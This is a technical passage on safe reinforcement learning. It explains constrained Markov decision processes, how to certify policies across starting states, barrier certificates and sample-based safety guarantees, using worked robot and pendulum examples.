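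Their result concerns long-run frequencies, but a similar one holds for total costs. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* considers the requirement that no run from a state accumulate more than M units of damage. If every run from x meets this requirement and damage is never negative, then a run that reaches y accumulates at most M after that point. Discounting weakens the guarantee, because the costs after step t can reach M/γ^t when discounted from that step. For γ = 0.99 and t = 100, that is about 2.7 times M. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, shows that a problem with a limit on every run's discounted cost can be rewritten as an ordinary problem without the limit, which dynamic programming can solve.

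A limit on every run may be impossible for any policy to meet. In Haviv's problem, half the runs from x enter the first region under any policy, and they spend 20% of their time there in bad states. A 12.5% limit on every run is therefore infeasible, as Haviv acknowledged.

Chong and colleagues suggest imposing limits only where decisions have an effect. The limit would apply to the two regions that follow a and b but not to the first region, and b would be the best choice at y whether a run began at y or at x. This gives up the original guarantee, because runs from x would spend an average of 15% of their time in bad states. Exempting the first region could also cause problems if an earlier decision affects the chance of entering it, because the exemption would remove a reason to avoid that region.

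A cost limit that must hold on every run can also be too strict when the policy is uncertain about its state. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover choosing between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and tunnel B is certainly clear. Driving over rocks costs 10, and the limit on the expected cost is 5. A sensor reports the terrain correctly 80% of the time. After a clear reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of only 2, but a limit of 5 on every run would still forbid it because the reading could be wrong.

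### Limits on every continuation

In the cave, a limit on expected cost has the opposite fault. The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a rocky reading and 2 after a clear one. The average of 5 is within the limit, so the best policy enters tunnel A either way. In half of its runs, it enters after a rocky reading, when the expected cost is over the limit, even though tunnel B is available. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction. In a simplified version, this policy earns 12, while choosing tunnel B at the outset earns 10. A rover that starts with the first policy but replans after a rocky reading earns less than either.

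Ho and colleagues require that, at each point in a run, the expected cost so far plus the discounted expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit. Under this rule, the rover enters tunnel A only after a clear reading. They prove that Bellman's principle holds for this formulation and that some optimal policy never randomises. Discounting still loosens the limit late in a run. If γ is 0.99 and the run has incurred no cost by step 100, a limit of 5 allows an expected discounted cost of 13.7 from that point.

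The structure of Haviv's example is common in safety problems. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that it arises whenever a policy has to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, and solves the problem by treating it as a zero-sum game.

*Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) studies limits on the probability that a vehicle is in a given region at each time. Its algorithm uses only decision rules that keep the probability distribution within the limits if the distribution already meets them. The resulting policy does not depend on the initial state. It may not be optimal, but it has a guaranteed minimum reward.

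Applying one limit at every state creates its own problem. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) demonstrates this with two states. From the first state, an agent can choose to move left towards failure or right towards the second state. It moves in the chosen direction with probability p and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state, it returns to the first with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal. Each step carries a penalty, so the agent prefers the shorter route left whenever the limit allows it.

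Suppose p = 0.8 and the probability of failure may be at most 0.9, a very lax limit chosen to make the effect visible. If the current policy is to go right, going left just once leads to failure with probability 0.89, which is within the limit, so the algorithm switches to left. Always going left leads to failure with probability 0.95, so the algorithm switches back, and the cycle never ends. Always going right would meet the limit, with a failure probability of 0.56. Lee and colleagues prevent the oscillation with an algorithm that builds up its constraints recursively.

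Using one limit for all states also brings back the problem of infeasible states. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* sets the limit at each state to the expected cost of a reference policy from there. The reference policy meets every limit, so no state is infeasible, and the new policy is guaranteed to be no more harmful than the reference from any state.

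Gan and Mandal also let the limit vary by state, and they apply it after every reachable history to the expected cost counted afresh from that point. The best policy may then need to depend on earlier states as well as the current one. In their example, runs start in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and both lead to s₃, where one action has reward 1 and cost 1. The limit is 0 from s₁ and 1 from s₂ and s₃. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take that action, because it would break the limit for runs from s₁. A policy with memory can take it after s₂ but not after s₁, for an expected reward of γ/2.

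Finding even an approximately best policy without memory is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist. For policies with memory, Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time algorithm. For each state, it approximates the set of reward and cost pairs that safe continuations can achieve. It then carries a target pair along the run instead of the full history. The resulting policy comes within a chosen margin of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most another chosen margin.

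If a language model's state is all the text so far, the state already contains the history, but there are far too many states for such a computation. The guarantee also covers only histories that the policy can produce. For any other history, the algorithm returns arbitrary fixed action probabilities.

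## From which other starting states can a given policy be certified?

A limit on expected cost from the starting state often implies only a very loose limit for later states. An engineer with a complete, finite model of the environment can calculate a fixed policy's expected cost from every state exactly. Without a model, runs from one starting state cannot certify the policy from states that those runs never enter.

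### Solving for every start at once

Let c(s) be the expected cost of one step in state s, and let P(s′ | s) be the probability that the next state is s′, both under the fixed policy. The expected cost from s is the cost of the first step plus the discounted expected cost of everything after it:

V(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′).

This gives one linear equation for each state. In matrix form the equations are V = c + γPV, and the solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1 (Xiao, 2022, *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*). The certified set consists of the states with V(s) ≤ d.

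The robot example needs a few more details before anyone can solve it. Suppose that each step on the Ramp brings one hard-braking event, after which the robot is still on the Ramp with probability 0.8 and has otherwise finished its trip. Each step in the Yard also brings one event. The robot then stays in the Yard with probability 0.75, moves to the Ramp with probability 0.2 and finishes with probability 0.05. With γ = 1, the equations are

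V(Corridor) = 0,

V(Ramp) = 1 + 0.8 V(Ramp), so V(Ramp) = 5,

V(Yard) = 1 + 0.75 V(Yard) + 0.2 V(Ramp), so V(Yard) = 8,

V(Dock) = 0.9 V(Corridor) + 0.1 V(Ramp) = 0.5.

With a limit of 1, the certified set contains the Dock and the Corridor.

When γ is 1, the equations have a unique solution only if runs from every state eventually end. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study the closely related task of proving that a policy reaches a target with probability 1. Their certificate gives each state a number, which falls on average with every step. The expected number of steps to the target is one such certificate, and it solves the same equations with a cost of 1 per step. They show that a certificate like this exists only if the policy reaches the target from every state, since a policy that succeeds from the usual start may still fail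 from states that the start cannot reach. If the robot could circle forever in some corner of the site, the equations would have no unique solution there, even if no trip from the Dock went near it.

The result depends on the accuracy of the model. If the engineer's transition probabilities out of each state are wrong by a total of η, and the largest V the engineer computes is B, then any V(s) may be wrong by up to γηB/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, η = 0.001 and B = 8, that is about 0.79, a large error when the limit is 1. This is a worst case, and the true error is usually smaller.

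### From single states to mixtures

For a fixed policy, the average cost J(β) is linear in the starting distribution, so the average constraint is a single linear inequality. For the robot it is

0.5 β(Dock) + 0 β(Corridor) + 5 β(Ramp) + 8 β(Yard) ≤ 1,

where the four shares are non-negative and add up to 1. Distributions that satisfy linear inequalities like these form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. The robot's has six.

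| Corner | Where trips start |
|---|---|
| Dock alone | 100% Dock |
| Corridor alone | 100% Corridor |
| Dock and Ramp | 88.9% Dock, 11.1% Ramp |
| Dock and Yard | 93.3% Dock, 6.7% Yard |
| Corridor and Ramp | 80% Corridor, 20% Ramp |
| Corridor and Yard | 87.5% Corridor, 12.5% Yard |

A starting distribution is safe on average exactly when it is a mixture of these six. The Ramp has a lower expected cost than the Yard, so its share of starts can be larger. Both shares can be larger when the remaining trips start in the Corridor, which has zero expected cost.

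Linearity also means that a policy that is safe at several starting distributions is safe at every mixture of them. Suppose the robot's trips start from each location in different proportions on the day and night shifts, and the average cost is within the limit on each shift. The owner can then lengthen one shift and shorten the other without a new check. The reverse doesn't hold, since a safe mixture can include some trips from the Yard even though the policy is unsafe when every trip starts there.

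### How far the starting distribution can shift

An owner often knows roughly where runs begin but not exactly. One measure of the difference between two distributions is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If the starting distribution moves by a distance t from β₀, the average cost can rise by at most t times the gap between the most and least costly states:

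J(β) ≤ J(β₀) + t (max V − min V).

For the robot, starting from the Dock, this gives 0.5 + 8t ≤ 1, so any shift of up to 0.0625 is safe, whichever states it favours. The bound is slightly cautious because it allows for probability moving out of the Corridor, where the expected cost is 0, but here all of it moves out of the Dock, where the expected cost is 0.5. The exact limit is 1/15, or about 0.067, which is the Yard's share in the table.

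Another measure is the density ratio, κ, the largest value of β(s)/β₀(s) over all states. If costs are never negative,

J(β) ≤ κ J(β₀),

because no state's share has grown by more than a factor of κ. This bound requires only the average cost at β₀, without any V(s) for individual states, so an engineer can use it with nothing more than test results. For trips that start 95% at the Dock and 5% in the Yard, J(β₀) is 0.875, so the policy is safe for κ up to 1/0.875, or about 1.14. The Yard's share can therefore rise to 5.7%, against a true maximum of 6.7%. The cap of d/β(s) on the cost from a single start is the case in which every run moves to s.

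Xiao points out that the ratio is finite only if β₀ gives positive probability to every state where β does. If all tests begin at the Dock, κ is infinite even if only one trip in a million begins elsewhere. Records of what happens during the tests help a little. One step into a trip from the Dock, the robot is in the Corridor with probability 0.9 or on the Ramp with probability 0.1, and it has incurred no cost. The average cost of starting from that mixture is therefore also 0.5, and a density ratio of 2 is safe. This certifies a mixture of 80% Corridor and 20% Ramp without measuring either state separately, but it doesn't help certify starts in the Yard.

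### Safe at a new distribution, but how good?

When the starting distribution changes, a policy can remain safe but earn far less reward than the best policy for the new distribution. Tercan and Ozay measure both safety and reward. A policy has (δ, ε)-regret at a starting distribution if it exceeds its cost limit by at most δ and earns a reward within ε of the best policy allowed the same excess. Allowing the same excess in the comparison prevents a policy from looking good merely because it broke the limit.

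In the Left and Right problem, the policy tuned for 60% of runs starting in Left misses the required score by 1/3 when that share rises to 80%. No policy allowed to miss by 1/3 earns more, so this policy has (1/3, 0)-regret. The policy tuned for 80% meets the required score at 60% but earns 0.25 less than the best policy there, so it has (0, 0.25)-regret.

Calculating ε requires R*(β), the highest reward that any safe policy can earn at the new distribution. Finding R*(β) normally means solving the whole constrained problem again, but Tercan and Ozay derive three upper bounds on it that avoid this step.

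The duality bound reuses the weight on safety, λ, from the original solution. Let W(s) now be the highest expected total of reward minus λ times cost that any policy can achieve from s. A policy within the limit has a cost of at most d, so its reward is at most its weighted total plus λd. Hence

R*(β) ≤ Σ β(s) W(s) + λd.

Neither W nor λ changes with β, so the bound is linear in β and takes one multiplication per state to compute. In Left and Right, where β is the share of starts in Left, λ is 1 for every β strictly between 0.5 and 1. The weighted total is then 0 from Left and 2 from Right, which gives a bound of 2(1 − β). This equals the true optimum for every β from 0.5 to 1. Below 0.5 the limit no longer binds, and the bound becomes loose because the true optimum stays at 1 while the bound rises towards 2 as β falls to 0.

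The perturbation bound treats a new starting distribution as a small change to the linear programme and multiplies the size of that change by a constant that depends on which limits bind and which actions the original solution uses. It limits the change in R* in both directions, so Tercan and Ozay also derive a lower bound from it. They state the underlying theorem for changes of any size, but it can fail when a change alters which limits bind. In Left and Right, the weight on safety jumps from 0 to 1 as β passes 0.5, so no bound proportional to the change in β can hold there. The upper bound on R* still holds in such cases because R* is concave. The lower bound does not, so an engineer should trust it only for small shifts.

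Concavity means that the best reward, R*, at a mixture of starting distributions is at least the same mixture of their separate best rewards. This holds because an optimiser can always combine the separate solutions, and it can often do better by letting safe starts offset unsafe ones. At β = 0.6, R* is 0.8, while the best rewards from Left and Right alone average 0.4. The concavity bound treats the uniform distribution as a mixture of the new distribution and single starting states, which gives an upper limit on R* at the new distribution. At β = 0.6 this limit is 1. Computing it requires solving the constrained problem once for each state and once for the uniform distribution, which is impractical for a large model.

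Tercan and Ozay compared the bounds on 100 random models, each with 100 states, three actions and two limits. They solved each model for a uniform starting distribution and then applied the bounds to 150 other starting distributions, grouped by total variation distance from uniform. The table gives the median gap between the bound and the true best reward, as a percentage of that reward.

| Distance from uniform | Duality | Perturbation | Concavity |
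|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.5 | 0.014% | 1.99% | 9.0% |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.048% | 3.69% | 18.7% |
| 0.75–1 | 0.297% | 9.11% | 61.2% |

The duality bound takes the least computation and is by far the tightest. But random models are probably an easy test. They kept about half of all possible transitions, so a run can jump to roughly 50 of the 100 states in one step, and its starting state soon matters little. Starting states matter more on a site like the robot's, where some areas are hard to reach from others.

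The duality bound is linear in the starting distribution, so one linear inequality is enough to guarantee near-optimality. The starting distributions that satisfy this inequality and the cost limits form a polytope, and at all of them the policy is safe and within ε of the best reward. The polytope may leave out other distributions where this is also true.

If a policy passes with the duality bound at every corner of a set of starting distributions, it also passes at every mixture of those corners. Checking the true regret at the corners is not enough, because a policy that is safe and near-optimal at each corner is safe at every mixture but may be far from optimal at some of them. In the Left and Right example, always staying is optimal from either state alone but earns 0.4 less than the best policy at β = 0.6.

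### A pendulum half in water

Tercan and Ozay's main example is a pendulum whose pivot lies at the surface of a body of water. A motor applies torque at the pivot to hold the pendulum upright. Under water, buoyancy offsets half of gravity. One constraint limits the time spent under water, and another limits energy use, measured as proportional to the square of the torque. They divided angle and speed into 50 intervals each, for 2,500 states, and allowed seven levels of torque.

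They then found the best policy for each of three starting distributions, one concentrated near the upright position, one at the bottom and one uniform. To see how well each policy transfers, they drew 100 random starting distributions and calculated the hit rate, the share that fell in the polytope of safe distributions with a regret of at most 0.01. For comparison, they calculated the true rate by solving the problem again for every draw.

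| Policy tuned for runs that start | Hit rate from the polytope | True hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near upright | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| At the bottom | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Anywhere (uniform) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The polytope took 0.03 seconds and the repeated solving about 16 minutes.

These rates measure safety and near-optimality together, but a policy can be safe without being near-optimal. Tercan and Ozay found that the policy tuned for upright starts breaks the energy limit under most other distributions. The policy tuned for bottom starts stays within its limits under a much broader range of distributions, but it uses so little torque that it usually earns too little reward. It therefore has the lowest hit rate of the three, despite being safer than the upright policy. Safety alone can be certified by dropping the inequality for reward and keeping the ones for cost.

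The uniform policy's rate of about a half may also be a poor measure of its safety margin. A policy that uses its whole budget at the uniform distribution is exactly at the limit there, so if the random draws scatter evenly around uniform, roughly half of them will put it over the limit.

The upright policy exceeds its energy budget from other starting states because the budget limits only the average use from a start that needs little energy. A pendulum that begins near the top stays there with small corrections, which leaves most of the budget unused. The optimiser can use the rest for hard pushes in positions that runs from the top seldom reach, since those positions add little to the average. When runs begin in those positions, the pushes account for a large part of the energy used.

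Tercan and Ozay also took three of the random distributions at which the upright policy had failed the test and estimated its worst regret over all mixtures of them. That regret is at most 0.29 by the duality bound and at least 0.24 by sampling the mixtures. The calculation covers only lost reward, since it assumes that the policy stays within its limits across the whole set.

### Why runs from the Dock cannot certify the Yard

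All these calculations assume that the engineer knows the costs and transition probabilities in every state. Suppose instead that the engineer has only records of trips from the Dock, and consider two sites where the Dock, the Corridor and the Ramp are identical. At the first, the Yard is as before, with an expected cost of 8. At the second, someone has resurfaced the Yard, and a robot that starts there leaves without braking hard.

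No trip from the Dock enters the Yard, so any set of records from such trips is equally likely at both sites. Any test for certifying the Yard that uses only these records therefore has the same chance of certifying it at both sites. If the test wrongly certifies the first site's unsafe Yard at most 5% of the time, it also certifies the second site's safe Yard at most 5% of the time. Ignoring the records and certifying one site in twenty at random would work just as well. Even a billion more trips from the Dock would not help.

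The same gap affects averages. If 10% of real trips begin in the Yard, the average cost is 1.25 at the first site, which is over the limit, and 0.45 at the second, which is well under it.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on this for tests of AI systems that observe only inputs and outputs. Suppose that dangerous inputs make up a share q of the test distribution and a larger share w of real use. Suppose also that an unsafe model's expected loss is higher by L on those inputs and that it otherwise behaves exactly like a safe model. After m random test inputs, any estimate of the risk in real use has, for at least one of the two models, an expected error of at least

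(wL/4)(1 − q)^m.

If q is positive, the bound shrinks as the test grows. With q = 0.001, it falls to about 5% of its starting value after 3,000 inputs. If q is 0, it stays at wL/4 however large m is. Srivastava gives the example of a language model whose test set contains almost no toxic messages, though almost all the messages from some of its users are toxic.

Akshay and colleagues show that certification can also be difficult when a state is reachable but rarely reached. In their example, a run can enter a state whose only exit leads to the target, and it takes that exit with only a tiny probability at each step. Until a run takes the exit, the records look just like those from an environment without one, where the policy never succeeds. If the exit probability is one in a thousand, a method needs about 3,000 samples to produce a correct certificate with 95% probability, and if it is one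 in a million, the method needs about 3 million. No fixed amount of data is enough for all environments of a given size.

They assume a known minimum, such as 0.01, for every transition probability that isn't zero. Rare exits then eventually appear in the data, and a method can learn a model accurate enough to yield a valid certificate. The amount of data their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of steps to the target. Their condition for a valid certificate failed in three of seven test problems, yet the certificate was valid in all seven, so the condition is cautious. But the method has to learn the transition probabilities in every state, including states that runs from the usual start never enter, so a minimum probability alone would not certify the Yard.

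### What would tell the two sites apart

An engineer who has a model of how the robot moves and brakes in the Yard, from its physics or from a survey of the surface, can tell the two sites apart and find the answer by solving the linear equations.

**Resets to other states.** *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of access to an unknown environment. Ordinary access allows runs only from the starting distribution. A local simulator can also return to any state visited in an earlier run, which would let the engineer start trips on the Ramp but not in the Yard. A generative model can produce the next state from any state and action, and some environments allow resets to a separate distribution that covers the state space more widely. Either of these could reach the Yard.

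Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that stronger access does not by itself make it practical to find the best policy in a large class. Checking one fixed policy is much easier, since the engineer can start it in the Yard many times and count the hard-braking events, subject to sampling error. Someone testing a language model on single prompts can likewise start a run from any prompt they can write, but there are far too many prompts to try them all. With an agent, they may also have to recreate the state of its tools and files.

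**Overlapping data.** Records from another policy that has worked in the Yard can help if that policy sometimes took the same actions there as the policy in question. The standard method reweights each record by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) studies what happens when the old policy never took some action that the new one would take. The weights are then infinite, and the data do not determine the new policy's value. The paper covers single decisions, but the same difficulty arises in whole runs. For a robot in the Yard, the records need to cover both the starting state and the actions that follow.

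Guarantees that hold from every state need a great deal of recorded data. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that improve an existing policy using only such data. These methods guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy is not much worse than the old one from any state, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it meets a fixed cost limit. One method changes the old policy only for actions that appear often enough in the data for a given state. In a test problem with 25 states and five actions, in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall, a useful guarantee at 95% confidence required about 1.83 million visits to a state-action pair before this method could change the policy for that pair.

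A state with plenty of data can lead to states with little. Scholl and colleagues show that a published safety proof for some of these methods fails because it assumes that uncertainty at the next state is never much greater than at the current one. If a state leads to 100 others with equal probability, each gets about a hundredth of its visits, so the uncertainty there is about ten times as large.

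**Smoothness.** If nearby states have similar expected costs, data from one state limit how high or low the expected cost can be in another. Khan and colleagues replace a single estimate for the region without data with a range. If the outcome must lie between two known values, those values give the range. In the robot's case, if the expected cost from the Yard is between 0 and 20 and 5% of trips start there, the average cost is between 0.475 and 1.475, so we can't tell whether the policy meets the limit of 1.

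A Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the average outcome can change per unit of distance between starting states, gives a tighter range. Suppose the robot's expected cost changes by at most 0.05 for each metre between starting points. The expected cost from the Corridor is 0, so from a new loading bay 10 metres away it is at most 0.5, and the engineer can certify the policy for that bay without running any trips from it. At 30 metres the bound is 1.5, which is too high to certify the policy.

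The result depends entirely on the rate and on the measure of distance. Data can show that a proposed rate is too low, but not that it holds where no one has collected data. A kerb at the entrance to the bay, for example, would violate it. Khan and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several rates to see how strong an assumption the conclusion needs. Proofs that cover a whole region of starting states often derive such a rate from the system's equations instead of guessing it.

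## How can a policy be proved safe from a whole region of starting states?

An engineer can prove a policy safe from a whole region by finding one function that bounds the risk from every state in it. Writing a separate equation for each state is impossible when states include positions and speeds, which can take infinitely many values. Without such a function, tests from some starting states can be evidence that nearby ones are safe, if the expected cost changes slowly with distance. Failing that, random sampling can bound the share of starting states that are unsafe, but it can't identify them.

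### Barrier certificates

Let V(s) be the probability that a run from s ever becomes unsafe, which corresponds to a safety cost of 1 on first entering an unsafe state, no other costs and γ = 1. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number of at least 0. B must be at least 1 in unsafe states, and in every other state its average after one step under the policy must be no higher than its current value. Barrier certificates are also called supermartingale certificates, because a supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average.

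The two conditions imply that V(s) ≤ B(s) for every state s. To see why, start many runs from s and freeze each one when it enters an unsafe state. The average of B over the runs starts at B(s) and never rises. B is at least 1 for each unsafe run and at least 0 for the others, so the share of runs that are unsafe after n steps is at most B(s). This holds for every n, so the probability of ever becoming unsafe is also at most B(s). For a limit of d, the certified set contains every state where B(s) ≤ d.

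Take a robot on a long ledge. At each step it moves one pace toward a cliff with probability 0.4 and one pace away with probability 0.6. Its state is its distance from the cliff, k paces, which has no upper limit. Let B(k) = (2/3)^k. At the cliff, k is 0 and B is 1. Anywhere else, the average after one step is

0.4 (2/3)^(k−1) + 0.6 (2/3)^(k+1) = (2/3)^k (0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3) = (2/3)^k,

so both conditions hold. B is 0.059 at seven paces and 0.039 at eight, so a limit of 5% certifies every start eight or more paces from the cliff. One formula has covered infinitely many starts.

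In this case B is exactly the probability of falling, but a looser function also works. With B(k) = 0.8^k, the average value of B drops by 2% at each step, and the certified set begins at 14 paces. The extra caution protects against errors in the model, because the looser certificate stays valid if the true probability of stepping toward the cliff is as high as 0.44. The exact certificate fails if that probability exceeds 0.4, and at 0.45 the chance of falling from eight paces is about 20%.

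The same reasoning applies to other non-negative costs. If a non-negative function U satisfies U(s) ≥ c(s) + γ × (the average of U after one step) in every state, then V(s) ≤ U(s).

V itself always meets the conditions, and it is the smallest function that does. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) similarly notes that existing barrier conditions give a lower bound on the exact safety probability that dynamic programming would compute. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that if a policy satisfies a specification with probability 1, its value function under a suitably designed reward can be converted into a certificate, given some technical conditions. Reinforcement learning already estimates value functions, so training could supply a candidate certificate. They tested this on small grid-worlds, where they could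 solve for the value function exactly. An estimate from a neural network would still need checking.

Some systems can't have a useful bound on the probability of *ever* becoming unsafe. If wind gusts follow a bell curve, arbitrarily strong ones are possible, and a drone that must stay inside a fixed area will eventually leave it. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026), a software toolbox, therefore bounds the risk over N steps. If B is at most a throughout the starting region and rises by at most b on average at each step, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least 1 − (a + Nb). With a = 0.01 and b = 0.0002, the risk is at most 5% over 200 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the bound on the risk exceeds 100% and is useless.

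### Finding a certificate with a neural network

Finding B is the hard part. Mazouz and colleagues restrict it to polynomials or to functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, which turns the search into an optimisation problem with reliable solvers. The engineer must supply the equations of motion and the size of the noise. Their benchmarks have one to six state variables.

A neural network can represent more functions, but training it on some states doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold at others. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore pairs a learner, which trains the network on sampled states, with a verifier, which searches the whole state space for places where the conditions fail. The verifier sends any counterexample back to the learner.

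*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) applies this loop to policies that must reach a target without entering an unsafe state. To ensure progress towards the target, B must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the run reaches it. The verifier divides the state space into cells and tests the centre of each. A cell passes only if the expected next value of B from the centre is below the lowest value of B in the cell by a margin. This margin is the cell size multiplied by a constant that combines the steepness of B, the policy and the dynamics, so it covers the largest possible change in the expected next value within the cell. If a cell fails, the verifier either divides it further or reports a counterexample. The learner adjusts both the policy and the certificate, so the policy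 that is proved safe may differ from the original.

Proving a high safety probability requires a very steep B. To prove 99.9999%, B must be at most one in a million where runs start and at least 1 in unsafe states. A margin based on the steepest part of B would be far larger than values near one in a million unless the cells were tiny. Badings and colleagues train the network to output the logarithm of B, which only has to rise from −13.8 to 0. In one example at 99.99%, this allowed cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension.

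On four benchmarks with two state variables, they proved 99.9999% in three minutes or less on average. Their baseline, which lacked the improvements, couldn't reliably prove even 90% for a pendulum within half an hour. With three variables, they proved 99.9999% on one benchmark and 99.99% on another. With four, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, pass whole sets of states through the network instead of single states and calculate bounds on every output each set could produce. The training loss penalises the worst value in those bounds, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate's conditions hold everywhere, without a separate verifier. The method succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 13 benchmarks with two to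 nine state variables. A competing tool, FOSSIL, succeeded in 70% of attempts on one benchmark with six variables and 80% on one with eight. These systems have no randomness, so the certificate proves that no run from the starting region ever becomes unsafe, rather than giving a probability.

### Smoothness between tested starts

An engineer without a certificate can use the smoothness of V directly, as with the new loading bay near the Corridor. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance and V(s) is below d, every start within a distance of

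(d − V(s)) / L

of s is also within the limit.

A policy can be proved safe from a whole region by testing a grid of starting states whose certified neighbourhoods together cover the region. Suppose V is the probability of failure, the limit is 5%, and each state variable runs from 0 to 1. Measure the distance between two states by their largest difference in any variable, and let L, the most V can change per unit of distance, be 0.2. If V is 3% at a tested start, it is at most 5% at every state within 0.1. If V is 3% at every tested start, five starts cover the range of one variable, 25 cover two variables, and 5ⁿ cover n. If V is 4% instead, the certified distance halves and each variable needs ten starts.

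| State variables | Starts to test if V is 3% at each | Starts to test if V is 4% at each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1 million |
| 10 | about 10 million | 10 billion |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 100 billion billion |

The grid also has to become finer as V approaches the limit, so it never quite reaches the edge of the safe region. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, it takes about 15,000 runs from one start to be 95% sure that V is at most one percentage point above its measured value. To be 95% sure of this for all 15,625 starts at once takes about 63,000 runs from each, or nearly a billion in total.

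Long runs can also make L very large. If one step can push two neighbouring states apart by a factor of 1.1, fifty steps can push them apart by a factor of 117. V can even jump, for example when two neighbouring starts lead to opposite sides of an obstacle. A barrier certificate avoids both problems, because its designer chooses a smooth B and compares only one step at a time. But if the verifier uses a grid, the number of grid points and the time for each round of checking still grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) notes.

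### Systems with a worst corner

Monotone systems can be checked without a dense grid. In these systems, raising any part of the state or of an outside disturbance never lowers any part of the next state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies such systems, including a traffic model in which more cars on one stretch of road now never means fewer cars on any stretch later. If the danger is also in one direction, such as too many cars, a box of starting states has a single worst corner. In the traffic model, if runs from the most crowded start with the heaviest inflow stay safe, so do all runs from the box.

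They prove that when the danger lies in one direction like this, a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate. They then train a neural network that is monotone by design and check it only at the corners of the boxes. For a population model with two variables, this took nine samples, while a method based on smoothness took a million. With three variables, the smoothness method used 64 million samples and had not finished after 12 hours, and with 50 it ran out of memory. The largest certificate covers a network of 13,659 oscillators based on a model of a power grid, and took about 13 minutes and 13,666 samples. In that case the method also found the controller.

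The number of boxes can still be large. A traffic example with only two variables needed 103,000 of them with a one-step lookahead. The proof for 1,000 stretches of road needed only about 151,000 samples because it used a 50,000-step lookahead. Many control problems also have no single worst corner. For a robot in a corridor, a position further to the left is safer near the right wall and more dangerous near the left one. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but all of the benchmarks are already monotone.

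| Method | Kind of system | State variables reached | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazouz and colleagues | Random, with bell-curve noise | 6 | Equations of motion and size of noise |
| Badings and colleagues | Random | 3, and 4 in half of attempts | Equations of motion, with a limit on their steepness |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Without randomness | 9 | Equations of motion |
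| Alavi and colleagues | Monotone, with bounded disturbances | 13,659 | A simulator |

### Guarantees from random starts

A grid takes a lot of computation because it must cover every start. Drawing starts at random takes much less, but the guarantee covers only most of them. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses the scenario approach, which derives guarantees from random samples. The tester runs the policy N times, drawing each start from the starting distribution. If every run is safe, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N the probability that the next run is unsafe is at most ε, because a policy with a failure rate above ε would pass all N runs with a probability below (1 − ε)^N.

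For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the tester needs N = 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one fails. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a pendulum and a power grid require the same number of runs.

The result applies to a run with a random start, and all the failures may come from one starting place. Suppose one trip in 200 begins in a loading bay where the robot always crashes, and all other trips are safe. There is a 22% chance that none of 299 random test trips starts in the bay, in which case the test certifies a failure rate of at most 1%. That bound is correct, since the true rate is 0.5%, but it doesn't protect trips that start in the bay.

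To bound the share of unsafe *starts*, the tester has to judge each sampled start. One run per start is enough if the system has no randomness. Otherwise the tester needs many runs from each start to tell whether V(s) is within the limit. If 299 random starts all pass, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of starts are unsafe.

Scenario optimisation applies the same idea to a quantity that the tester fits to the data. The simplest such quantity is the highest cost seen in N runs. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the probability that the next run exceeds this cost is at most ε. A more flexible quantity, such as the boundary of a safe region, requires more runs because it can match chance features of the sample.

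In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) fit two approximate barrier certificates in this way to runs from an unknown environment, one that tolerates few violations and one that tolerates more. They treat states that only the second certificate accepts as tentatively unsafe, and use a generative network to produce more of them as starting points for further training. The guarantee assumes that sampled runs are representative of real use and that all the initial states are already safe, so the method can extend a safe starting region but can't establish the first one.

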